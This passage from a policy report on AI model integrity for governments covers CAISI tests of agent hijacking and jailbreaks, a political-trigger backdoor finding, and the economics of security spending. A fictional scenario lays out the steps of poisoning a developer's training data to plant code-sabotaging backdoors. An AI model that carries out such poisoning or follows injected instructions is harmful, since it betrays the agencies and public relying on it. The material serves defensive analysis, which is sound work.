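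| Case | What changed | Quality of the evidence | Protection most likely to have worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Training data, or only web pages the model read | Weak; inferred from behaviour | Data filters and source records, or distrust of retrieved text |
| Grok | Instructions | Good on the change, poor on who made it | Two-person approval enforced by software |
| Model-sharing sites | Code and files around the weights | Clear opportunity; official R1 code looked clean | Approved versions, number-only formats, isolated loading |
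| Binance | Surrounding software, perhaps the AI tool itself | Good on the tool's involvement, poor on how | Isolated machines and restricted permissions |

In all four cases, the weak point was outside the weights file. That may partly reflect what outsiders can see, but it is a reason for governments not to spend their whole integrity budget on inspecting weights.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

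Governments can test models themselves instead of waiting for incidents. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private ones that CAISI built with universities and other agencies. The testers ran DeepSeek's weights locally instead of using the company's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore don't cover anything DeepSeek adds on its own servers.

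The models differed most in security. CAISI defines agent hijacking as putting malicious instructions into data that an agent may read, such as an email or a website. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. In the jailbreaking test, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of the malicious requests, while the American models answered 8 per cent.

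NIST's summary says R1-0528 was hijacked 12 times as often as the American models, but it doesn't give the underlying rates. The ratio could mean 12 per cent of the time against 1 per cent, or 96 per cent against 8 per cent. An agency needs those rates to decide whether to let an AI agent read its email.

CAISI also tested for political slant, using a set of questions about Chinese history and politics, which iHLS reports numbered 190. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, alleges that DeepSeek covertly manipulates answers because Chinese law requires it. CAISI's figures support the existence of a slant but don't show its cause, and a developer obeying its own government could introduce one without any outside attacker.

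Later evaluations make it harder to generalise about Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. CAISI hid 31 publicly available hijacking attacks in emails, calendar events and documents to try to make models carry out four malicious tasks. For each model, it picked the attacks that worked best and then tested them on new scenarios. GLM-5.2 was never hijacked in this test. In a second test, where an automated system kept refining the attacks, it resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones, though this test used only one task and one place to hide the attacks.

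Part of that remaining gap may come from how CAISI set up the comparison. In the security tests, the American models ran with their developers' extra safeguards switched on, while GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models ran without any. CAISI did this to match what a typical user would get, which is sensible, but it means the results reflect the added safeguards as well as the models themselves. An agency that hosts GLM-5.2 could add its own filters. It could also remove the model's built-in refusals, as CAISI points out.

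A model's political slant can also vary with the language used to test it. CAISI found in late 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An English-only test would have missed most of the slant. An embassy that uses a model to summarise Chinese documents should test it in Chinese.

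Independent testing also corrects sellers' claims. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models released roughly two months earlier. CAISI (2026) tested it on benchmarks chosen and committed to in advance, some of them unpublished, and found it about eight months behind.

The first of two main objections to this programme is political. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, welcomed the DeepSeek results as showing that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI should expect doubts about its neutrality when its department wants American companies to win. Outsiders can settle some of those doubts by downloading the same model weights and repeating the public tests, but they can't repeat the private ones.

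The second objection is that testing comes too late. A former leader of AI diplomacy at the State Department writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results languished inside the government. CAISI published its evaluation of R1 at the end of September. By then, downloads of DeepSeek models from sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January. Britain's AI Security Institute had published no separate assessment of any Chinese model before Kimi K3 in July 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out within weeks of the model, but it covered only whether Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI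 model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

A more basic problem is that these tests mostly do not measure model integrity. A model that is easy to hijack will follow instructions from anyone who can get text into its input, whereas a backdoor gives control to the attacker who planted it. CAISI's list of benchmarks for GLM-5.2 includes no search for hidden triggers, and its V4 Pro evaluation covers only capability and cost. A good result in either evaluation does not rule out tampering.

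Private researchers have come closer to testing for a trigger. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* gives an example in which R1 wrote secure code for a task, but introduced severe flaws when the prompt said the customer was a financial institution based in Tibet. The flawed version stored secret values directly in the code and wasn't valid in the programming language it used. This looks like a backdoor, but it could also be an accident of training. A model that has learned to treat Tibet as a forbidden subject might do worse work when the word appears, and a saboteur would have little reason to write code that doesn't run.

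The effect is in some doubt. A commenter on *gersonkroiz's Shortform*, discussing what appears to be a re-test by gersonkroiz, read DeepSeek's answers to prompts without added political wording and judged them "wildly insecure" too. If ordinary prompts often produce insecure code, a few insecure answers to prompts about Tibet are weak evidence that the political wording is responsible. The comment is one reader's impression of one dataset, so it doesn't refute CrowdStrike's finding, but it shows why such a test needs many neutral prompts for comparison.

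### How exposed governments are

The public figures on government use of AI are too old and too general to measure exposure well. The 64 per cent figure from the Ernst & Young survey that Banerjee and Aarne cite combines daily users with people who use AI several times a week, so the share of daily users is presumably lower. Banerjee and Aarne also report that Defense Department AI contracts rose from 254 to 657 in the year to August 2023, and that the department accounted for 95 per cent of the potential value of all federal AI contracts. Those counts are more than three years old and predate the large agreements of 2025, so they probably understate current use.

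Even up-to-date totals would not show which models an agency runs or what they can do, which matters most after an incident. Ten officials who let an agent change records in a benefits system are more exposed than a thousand who use a chatbot to edit their writing. An agency would need a register of which model versions it runs, where they came from, which offices use them and what each can do without human approval, so that it could work out within hours whether a newly discovered backdoor affected it.

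### Why so few cases are public

The Grok and Binance incidents became public partly because they were easy to notice. Grok posted its strange answers publicly on X, and billions of dollars left Binance through transactions that outside firms could trace. Tampering that made a model slightly worse at spotting fraud would not be so visible. Without a reliable backdoor detector, the agency using that model might mistake the errors for ordinary unreliability.

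People who do notice something may have reasons to keep quiet. Segal points out that an employee infected during a fake job interview can't report it without admitting that they were looking for another job on a company laptop. He says he doesn't know whether this happened at Binance. He suggests that employers promise in advance not to punish such reports. This costs almost nothing and would suit government agencies too. Companies also withhold details for defensible reasons, as Binance has, but other organisations with similar AI tools then can't check whether they have the same weakness.

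The FBI blames the Binance theft on TraderTraitor, a North Korean state-sponsored group, and North Korea denies it. If the FBI is right, hackers working for a state have already exploited a company's internal AI tool. That falls far short of planting a backdoor in a frontier model, and none of the cases here is a confirmed example of a state doing so.

The lack of public cases is more reassuring if most successful attacks would come to light. Suppose, purely for illustration, that investigators discover and publish 5 per cent of them. If there had been 20 successful attacks, the chance that none was public would be about 36 per cent (0.95²⁰). With a 50 per cent discovery rate, it would be about one in a million. Frequent, crude attacks would probably have left more traces by now, but the public record can't rule out a few careful ones, especially if the attackers haven't yet used their triggers.

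## What underinvestment costs: economic models and past failures

Nobody knows how often attackers succeed in tampering with AI models, so governments must decide how much to spend on prevention without the number they most need. Economists have studied a similar problem in ordinary computer security for about 25 years. Their work explains fairly well why companies may spend too little, but it gives only rough guidance on how much would be enough. Most of it does not address whether waiting makes an eventual incident more expensive.

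### Why a developer may spend too little

Some of the best evidence comes from disputes over cash machine withdrawals. In America, the bank had to prove that the customer was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, and it was almost impossible to meet. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* describes how banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security. Anderson concludes that trouble is likely wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails.

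AI developers are often in the position of the British banks. If a compromised model approves false benefit claims or writes flaws into a tax office's software, the agency and the public bear most of the loss, while the developer may lose a contract and some of its reputation. The loss can also fall on people who never chose the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that acts on a poisoned document and harms whoever it is dealing with. Economists call these costs externalities. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, concluded that externalities can make it rational for private firms to underinvest in cybersecurity.

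Companies also have less reason to invest when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The harm from a well-hidden backdoor closely fits that description.

A second problem is that buyers cannot observe a model's integrity. The standard illustration is a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay about $2,000 at most. At that price the owners of good cars keep them, so only bad cars remain for sale and the price falls to $1,000. Models made with expensive data checks could be driven out of the market in the same way. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that cheap, unaudited AI agent services will drive out carefully checked ones. The comparison is imperfect because a car seller knows which cars are bad, while a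 developer may not know that its own model is poisoned.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) adds that the way developers sell their models may lead them to underinvest in safety. In Tsoy's mathematical model, one developer supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The developer decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the fee. Because the firms keep part of the benefit, the developer may spend less than would be best for the whole industry. The firms tend to spend more than would maximise the industry's profit, since having fewer accidents helps each one compete. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers errors that become rarer with more training data, so his results don't describe a saboteur who adapts. But the bargaining problem would apply to integrity too, because clean training data benefits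 every customer of a model.

Competition between developers could make matters worse. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), points out that companies racing to build better models may treat security as a burden that slows them down, especially if they think their rivals are not taking it on. It also gives the opposing case, that frontier developers want to protect their intellectual property, have plenty of money and expertise, and in several cases have published security commitments. These incentives do more to prevent theft than tampering. Banerjee and Aarne accept that an integrity failure would hurt a developer's reputation, but that can happen only if somebody discovers the failure and traces it to the developer.

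### The Gordon-Loeb model

The most widely used model of how much to spend on security comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. It needs a few quantities. Let v be the probability of a breach if a firm spends nothing extra, L the loss that a breach would cause, and z the amount the firm spends. S(z,v) is the probability of a breach that remains after the spending. (Gordon and Loeb treat the chance that anyone attacks separately and include it in L. Here v covers both the attack and its success.) The firm chooses z to make this as large as possible:

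net benefit = [v − S(z,v)]L − z

The part in brackets is the reduction in the probability of a breach. Multiplying it by L gives the expected loss that the spending prevents, and subtracting z accounts for the cost of protection. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before and that no amount of money removes the risk completely. The firm should therefore keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss.

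They worked out the answer for two families of S:

S = v/(αz + 1)^β  and  S = v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β describe how effective the spending is. For both families, the best z never exceeds vL/e, where e is about 2.718, or about 37 per cent of the expected loss. The best amount is often much lower. In the first family with β equal to 1, for example, it never exceeds 25 per cent of the expected loss.

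In the second family, less intuitively, a very vulnerable system may not be worth protecting. If significantly reducing the risk costs too much, the firm does better to spend its money on moderately vulnerable systems. The same may be true of web data. When poisoned text would pass even an expensive filter, a government might do better to limit what the model can do.

The 37 per cent ceiling does not hold for every plausible S, and Gordon and Loeb did not prove that it does. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed cases that meet all their conditions but in which the best level of spending is close to 50 per cent of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition on the smoothness of S, the best level came close to 100 per cent. In those extreme cases, each dollar reduces risk almost as much as the one before, so it makes sense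 to keep spending until almost no risk is left.

The ceiling can also fail because attackers respond. Gordon and Loeb keep the threat fixed, whereas *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) includes an attacker who chooses how much effort to make. When the attacker can choose, the level of spending derived from the original model is often too low, and a defender may rationally spend up to the full loss a breach would cause.

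Other assumptions in the model also fit government use of AI poorly. Gordon and Loeb say that their model is not meant for national assets or catastrophic losses, because it treats a small chance of ruin as equivalent to a guaranteed loss of the same average size. They assume that a firm can add protection in small amounts, but a half-finished shielded building is of little use. They also leave out cases where one investment protects many things that could all fail together, as when government offices share an AI model. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) relaxes a different simplification by allowing attacks to arrive in bursts. A finance ministry should not use 37 per cent as a cap on its budget, but it is still sensible to compare the cost of protection with the loss it prevents.

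### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer's model has a 5 per cent chance each year of a successful attack that would cost the public $20 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. Suppose also that spending z a year on security lowers the probability of a successful attack from v to S = v/(1 + z/$100m), so that spending $100 million a year would halve the risk.

The first dollar of spending then prevents $10 of expected loss, and later dollars prevent less. The best total satisfies (1 + z/$100m)² = 10, which gives about $216 million. Spending that much cuts the chance of an attack succeeding from 5 per cent to about 1.6 per cent and the expected loss to about $316 million. The public's total cost, including the spending, falls from $1 billion to about $532 million a year.

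Now suppose the developer would bear only $1 billion of the $20 billion loss. Its own expected loss is then $50 million a year, so its first dollar of spending saves it only 50 cents. The developer does best by spending nothing, even though that dollar would save the public $10. The next table changes only how much of the loss the developer bears.

| Loss the developer bears | Its best spending per year | Expected public loss per year | Spending plus expected loss |
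|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0 | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| $2 billion | $0 | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| $5 billion | $58 million | $632 million | $691 million |
| $10 billion | $124 million | $447 million | $571 million |
| $20 billion | $216 million | $316 million | $532 million |

A developer that bore half the loss would spend enough to achieve more than 90 per cent of the possible saving. In this example, at least, a government would not need to make developers responsible for the whole loss. But raising a developer's share from 5 to 10 per cent would not change how much it spends.

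The example shows how underspending can arise, but not whether delay raises the cost of an incident, because it covers a single period and fixes the loss, L, at $20 billion. Later incidents would be more expensive only if L grew while the government or developer waited.

### Why late repair could cost more

Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional story set in late 2028, when AI agents write about 95 per cent of new code at the top US technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers trick staff at a leading AI developer into revealing their login details, get into its systems and work out which data its filters let through. They then flood public code repositories with poisoned examples designed to pass those filters. The developer's next coding model adds subtle flaws when it recognises American software, but rarely enough that its error rate looks normal.

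Within weeks of its release, millions of engineers are using the model, and the attackers exploit the flaws to enter financial, military and industrial systems. The developer discovers the tampering nine months later. By then nobody can separate safe code from poisoned code, so government and industry have to rewrite years of work.

The story's assumption about coding is its most realistic part. Banerjee and Aarne note that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said AI had written all of his code contributions in December 2025. The attack would require many steps to succeed in a row, and nobody has shown that an outsider could plant such a precise backdoor in a frontier model. The ending also seems exaggerated, because software companies keep a history of every change and could identify what had been added in nine months and leave older code alone. Reverting to the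 earlier version, however, would remove nine months of security fixes along with the flaws.

The story is right that the cost of repair depends on how long the tampering goes undetected. If a model contributes the same amount of code each month and engineers must recheck all of it, discovering the tampering after one month instead of nine reduces the work by eight-ninths. Records also reduce the work, because an agency that has logged which model wrote which code can check that code alone instead of everything that changed. The log costs little to keep, and nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards. These savings are the strongest argument for early spending, but they support monitoring and record-keeping much more directly than they support expensive buildings.

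Replacing the model could be costly too. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token, so the hypothetical model with 5 trillion weights and 100 trillion tokens would need about 3 × 10²⁷ calculations. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second and rents for $3 an hour, repeating the whole run would cost about $2.5 billion and take a cluster of 100,000 chips nearly a year. The developer might avoid a full rerun, but it would first have to find the bad data. If the poison was in the post-training data, it could repeat only that stage, and if it had kept trustworthy checkpoints, it might restart partway through.

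Customers who had not built their systems around a single model could switch to another supplier or an older version instead of waiting for the new one. It is harder to find substitutes for secure buildings and chips with long lead times, so a developer that had neglected them might have to keep training in a facility it knew had weak security.

### Four expensive failures

No AI incident has yet tested these arguments on a large scale, so the nearest evidence comes from conventional technology. This evidence has two weaknesses. A list of famous disasters leaves out the organisations that neglected security and suffered no disaster. The published totals also include all the damage, when earlier spending would have prevented only part of it.

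The SolarWinds attack is the closest to the 2028 story. In 2020, hackers whom the US government later identified as Russian foreign intelligence officers altered updates to Orion, a network management program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. They inserted their code while the company's system was assembling the program, so the updates carried a genuine SolarWinds signature. Up to 18,000 customers installed them. Anne Neuberger, who led the White House response, said in February 2021 that the attackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The first altered updates went out in March, and the security company FireEye discovered them in December, about nine months later, as in the story.

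Nobody has published a reliable total cost for the SolarWinds attack. The cyber-risk firms BitSight and Kovrr estimated insured losses at $90 million, but this leaves out most of the government's costs and the value of what the attackers stole. SolarWinds agreed to pay $26 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit, while agencies and customers had to pay for much of their own investigation and repair. SolarWinds might have detected the attackers' change to its Orion software by building the program on two separate systems and comparing the results. An even simpler measure, using firewalls to block outgoing connections from Orion servers, could have stopped the later stages of the attack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that this would have neutralised the malware.

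A similar attack through an AI model could be harder to repair. SolarWinds' engineers could find the malicious lines and issue a clean version within days, but nobody can reliably remove a backdoor from a model's weights. However, the SolarWinds attack did not lead to anything like the mass rewriting of software that Banerjee and Aarne imagine.

NotPetya, malware that the US and British governments attribute to the Russian military, did far more damage. It spread in June 2017 through updates to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax accounting program. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya*, published in Wired in 2018, gives a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage. That includes $870 million at the drug company Merck, $400 million at FedEx's European business and about $300 million at the shipping company Maersk. The victims and their insurers paid. The small firm behind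 M.E.Doc could never have covered such losses, so it had no financial reason to spend as much on security as its software's place in other companies' networks justified. The firm is a real counterpart to the developer in the example who does best by spending nothing.

Three months before the attack, Microsoft had released a fix for one of NotPetya's main ways of spreading. The malware could also use stolen passwords to reach machines with the fix, but dividing networks into separate parts would have slowed it. Greenberg reports that Maersk had approved and budgeted for a security overhaul, but that senior IT managers never carried it out because their bonuses did not depend on it. Money alone would not have solved that problem. Maersk recovered a vital directory of its network only because a power cut in Ghana had kept one copy offline, which shows why clean copies should be stored deliberately.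 But NotPetya was obvious within hours because it wrecked computers, so its $10 billion cost is a poor guide to the cost of a model that quietly gives bad answers.

The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover visibly stopped production for about five weeks, which makes it less like AI tampering. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. The company bore over half of the cost, and its suppliers and dealers much of the rest. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan, though taxpayers would pay the full amount only if the company repaid nothing.

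Jaguar Land Rover did not say at the time how the attackers got in, so it is hard to identify what spending would have stopped them. The company was already paying for cybersecurity as part of an £800 million IT contract it signed with Tata Consultancy Services in 2023. The case is a useful comparison for AI because other businesses depended on the carmaker. Suppliers with no say in its security lost income when that security failed, and government offices that rely on one AI model could be equally exposed to its developer's decisions.

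The US programme to remove Huawei equipment is an example of the cost of reversing a purchase. Nobody has publicly shown that the equipment was used for sabotage. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned American companies not to buy from Huawei or ZTE, both Chinese manufacturers. Some small rural phone companies had bought their equipment anyway because it was cheap. In December 2020 Congress set aside $1.9 billion to replace it, but the Federal Communications Commission later put the eligible costs at $4.98 billion. Congress did not authorise the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024.

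If the government had helped these companies buy other equipment from 2012, it would have needed to pay only the difference in price, probably much less than $4.98 billion, although some of the equipment would have needed replacing by now anyway. This case is the clearest evidence of the four that delay is expensive, but it is also the least similar to AI. An agency can replace a model over a network connection, without sending engineers up towers, and might need only weeks if it hasn't built too many tools around it.

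### The case against spending early

Critics of early spending can reasonably object that nobody knows the probabilities. Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple way to determine them, and Mitch and colleagues note that there is little precedent for a security lapse at an AI company causing serious harm to society. The best level of public spending depends heavily on these probabilities. In the invented example, it is zero if the annual chance of a successful attack is 0.5 per cent, $41 million if the chance is 1 per cent and $532 million if it is 20 per cent.

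Spending too little can be a much more expensive mistake than spending too much, though. If a government spends $216 million and the true chance is only 0.5 per cent, it wastes about $148 million after counting the small benefit. If it spends nothing and the true chance is 20 per cent, it is about $2.5 billion a year worse off than if it had spent the $216 million. This favours spending something before the evidence is complete. But the same reasoning can justify almost any precaution if the imagined disaster is large enough, so officials also need to check whether the protection works. If halving the risk cost $1 billion instead of $100 million, even a government that counted the whole $20 billion loss should spend nothing. Officials can pay experts to attack a protected system, so they can learn more about how well the protection works than about what foreign intelligence services are planning.

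Protection that relies on finding flaws one at a time may work badly. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. A part-time attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender with 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but has only a 1 per cent chance of having found the attacker's bug. (The paper gives 100,000 and 10 per cent, which do not follow from its figures.) Searching a model for every possible trigger may be just as unrewarding. The example is a much weaker objection to measures that block many attacks at once, such as restricting a model's permissions.

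Early spending may also buy defences that soon become obsolete, as happened to many of TrojAI's backdoor detectors when large language models arrived. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the Gordon-Loeb model over several periods and finds that an expected change in technology can reduce the best level of spending. In the invented example, a 60 per cent chance that new training methods would make the protection useless before it did any good would reduce the best level of spending from $216 million to $100 million.

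That is still a substantial sum, and the risk of obsolescence varies. A detector tuned to this year's models could be worthless in two years, but a record of where training data came from would still be useful after the architecture changed. The objection is therefore strongest against large purchases of specific detection tools, and weaker against record-keeping or training for specialists, who can learn new methods.

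Security rules can also impose costs that don't appear in a security budget. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could keep smaller companies out of the market and slow American developers while foreign competitors face no such requirements. In the Gordon-Loeb model, z (the investment in security) should include the cost of these delays, so a calculation that counts only equipment and salaries will understate the cost of protection.

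The most practical objection is that ordinary cybersecurity may return more for the same money. Blocking unnecessary outgoing connections could have neutralised the SolarWinds malware, and better-divided networks would have limited NotPetya. Even the fictional attack of 2028 begins with stolen login details. Stronger logins, prompt updates and separated networks protect against ransomware and theft as well as tampering, so they are useful even if nobody ever attacks a model. But they do not stop an outsider from publishing poisoned text, and they cannot show an agency whether the model it bought had been tampered with. An agency with weak basic security should usually fix that first. A frontier developer that already has good basic security is likely to gain more from protecting its training data and recording what happens to that data than from improving basic security further.

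## What experts rank as the most valuable investments

A government can use an economic model to help decide how much to spend on a protection once it knows what the protection costs and how well it works. Nobody knows either for most ways of protecting AI, so governments have to rely partly on expert judgement. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) had experts compare 68 possible projects across AI security as a whole, which includes the theft of models and attacks by AI agents as well as tampering.

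### How the experts scored the projects

More than 20 experts took part, in three groups with different tasks. Researchers from RAND and the security company Irregular interviewed five of the 30 senior people they had invited and drew up a first list of 60 projects. At a workshop, 14 people (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) then added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Afterwards, seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers searched public sources for existing work on it.

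Gekker and colleagues converted the importance ratings to a much wider scale, on which 1 became −10, 2 became 0, 3 became 1, 4 became 10 and 5 became 100. They say this reflects how the scoring guide had described the ratings in words. They then calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Effort covers every kind of difficulty, including coordination between organisations, so the result is not a return per dollar. The last term assumes that a new project would achieve an equal share of what all projects on its topic achieve together.

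| Rank | Most important | Score | Most cost-effective | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National deterrence strategy | 46.89 | Hub for security tools and guidance | 2.29 |
| 2 | Sharing information and incident reports | 46.75 | Specifications for top-tier red teams | 1.27 |
| 3 | Permission systems for AI agents | 46.00 | Incident response plans | 1.00 |
| 4 | Confidential computing | 42.73 | Risk framework for AI agents | 0.84 |
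| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | 41.00 | Study of AI attacking its own host systems | 0.65 |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships | 38.50 | Sharing information and incident reports | 0.59 |
| 7 | Audits of AI companies and systems | 36.83 | Technical security standards | 0.54 |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware for weights | 35.54 | Study of AI's effects on society | 0.53 |
| 9 | Mathematical proof of security properties | 35.20 | Shared terminology | 0.51 |
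| 10 | Risk framework for AI agents | 33.14 | Government background checks | 0.48 |

(Information sharing combines three of the original projects. The table gives the score of the highest-ranked one on each side.)

A deterrence strategy would set out how the United States might respond, for example with sanctions, if another state stole or sabotaged its AI. Only senior officials could get the departments involved to agree on one. The hub would be a curated online collection that a small team could start. The hub's importance score was 8.75, less than a fifth of the strategy's, but its final score was higher because the formula divides importance by a figure for effort and existing work, which was about 3.8 for the hub and about 260 for the strategy.

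Deterrence is also less useful against tampering than against theft or open sabotage. A government has to discover an attack and identify the attacker before it can punish anyone, and it might never find a well-hidden backdoor.

Only information sharing and the risk framework for agents appear on both published lists, one for importance and one for cost-effectiveness. Based on scores alone, audits deserved a place on both more than the framework did. The framework made the importance list only because merging the information-sharing projects freed a place. Audits had the second-highest cost-effectiveness score, 1.74, but Gekker and colleagues left them off that list because they were already on the importance list.

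### How much the order depends on a few votes

The published averages are precise enough to work out some of the individual votes. The deterrence strategy's average of 46.89 is possible only if nine people rated it, with four giving it 5, two giving it 4, two giving it 3 and one giving it 2. If one of the four had given it 4 instead of 5, its average would have fallen to 36.89 and its rank from first to seventh, counting the information-sharing projects separately.

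The wider scale affects the ranking just as much. On the original scale of 1 to 5, the strategy averages 4.0, and at least six other projects score higher. Confidential computing, which uses protected areas of a chip to shield weights and data while a model is running, would lead with about 4.4, because all 11 people who rated it gave it 4 or 5. The wider scale is defensible, since one vital project may be worth more than several useful ones, but it makes the order depend mostly on how many people gave the top mark. The lists are therefore better evidence that these projects belong near the top than that any one of them comes first.

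Gekker and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the cost-effectiveness scores. They could count only public work, but companies and governments do much of their security work in private. If the researchers missed the only project on a topic, that topic's score would be twice what it should be.

Some of the authors also have a financial interest in the results. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells audits and red-team exercises (simulated attacks by hired experts) to AI companies and governments, and two of them own shares in it. They disclose that the recommendations on red teams, audits, partnerships and standards could expand Irregular's market. A fourth author co-founded a company that makes oversight tools for AI agents. RAND gave this disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias.

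These interests can't explain the whole ranking, because the workshop participants cast the votes and Irregular has no obvious product to sell in deterrence. But its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop, so they had some influence over what the participants considered. Before spending heavily on red-team specifications because they ranked second, a government should consult people who don't sell red-team exercises.

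### Where poisoning and backdoors rank

The ranking does not show how highly the experts valued work on data poisoning or backdoor detection. Gekker and colleagues published scores for only 20 of the 68 projects, and none of those 20 is specifically about either topic. If such projects were on the list, they ranked outside the top ten on both measures.

The formula may have counted against them because many researchers already work on backdoor detection, so a new project would get only a small share of the credit. That would be a poor reason to neglect the problem, because existing work, including TrojAI, has not produced a dependable detector for large models.

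Some of the highly ranked projects address tampering. The deterrence strategy covers sabotage, and the incident response plans would include returning to a checkpoint known to be safe. According to the chapter on audits, reliable tools do not yet exist for many attacks specific to AI, and existing audit procedures are poorly suited to training-data poisoning. Audits could therefore check for some kinds of tampering only after detection research succeeds.

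*Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, a brief by Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute, puts poisoning much higher, listing it first among three risks that it says are slowing the use of AI agents. However, it accepts as established the claim that one researcher backdoored DeepSeek R1, and concludes from it that American developers are certainly vulnerable. The evidence for that case is too weak to support such a firm conclusion.

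### How long the higher security levels would take

The chapter on public-private partnerships estimates that AI developers could reach SL3 within about one year and SL4 within two to three years using private investment, and that SL5 would take at least five years and need active support from national security agencies. The chapter doesn't explain the basis for these estimates, which did not come from the workshop.

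If the estimates are right, a developer that started in July 2026, when the paper came out, would reach SL3 in mid-2027, SL4 between mid-2028 and mid-2029, and SL5 no earlier than mid-2031. RAND designed the levels around theft, so a developer at SL5 might still train on poisoned web pages.

The estimates also show a gap in the cost-effectiveness list, because its formula has no term for how long a project takes or the harm from starting late. A hub would be just as easy to set up in 2028 as now, but a government that wants SL5 protection by 2031 has to begin almost immediately.

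### Government red teams and the 1997 precedent

The most widely supported proposal is for government experts to attack AI developers, with permission, and report what they find. Its supporters cite Eligible Receiver, a classified 1997 US exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The exercise exposed weak defences and a poorly coordinated response, and led to a military task force that was the forerunner of US Cyber Command.

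Banerjee and Aarne would split such an exercise in two, because few people can both break into a well-defended network and corrupt a model. Intelligence agencies would try to get into a developer's systems. Specialist companies would then start with some access and try to sabotage or subvert a model. They would work on copies of the training systems to avoid ruining a real training run. One or two developers would volunteer in the first year, and two or three more in the second. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

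The 1997 exercise is good evidence that a demonstration can push a government into action, though it is a single success, and nobody cites the exercises whose findings officials ignored. It is weaker evidence that red teams can test for poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne say they aren't sure how to test attacks on pre-training data. The poison might disappear in post-training, and if it survived in a real model, the developer might have to restart training.

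*Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, Miyazono's essay for the US think tank Institute for Progress, gives the most detailed budget. It proposes a $250 million pilot run by a new AI Security Office under the Defense and Commerce departments. Fourteen contracts of $10 million each would go to teams that attack or defend models, and three of $15 million each would pay for secure computing clusters and prototype SL4 data centres. These contracts total $185 million, and the essay does not break down the remaining $65 million. If the pilot went well, Congress could expand it into a programme costing several billion dollars.

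Miyazono's timetable looks too short. The contracts would start on day 60, and the attackers would have to demonstrate data poisoning on released models by day 180. That leaves them about four months, but the prediction in the DeepSeek case was that planted text would take about six months to show up in new models. A team could poison the fine-tuning of an open model much faster, but that would not test how well developers filter web data.

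Nevo, writing for the same think tank, wants the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA to run exercises every three months, using physical break-ins and secret software flaws as well as ordinary hacking. The exercises would be part of a two-to-three-year sprint covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared services such as counterintelligence. The sprint is meant to give the government the option of SL5 protection without requiring anyone to use it yet.

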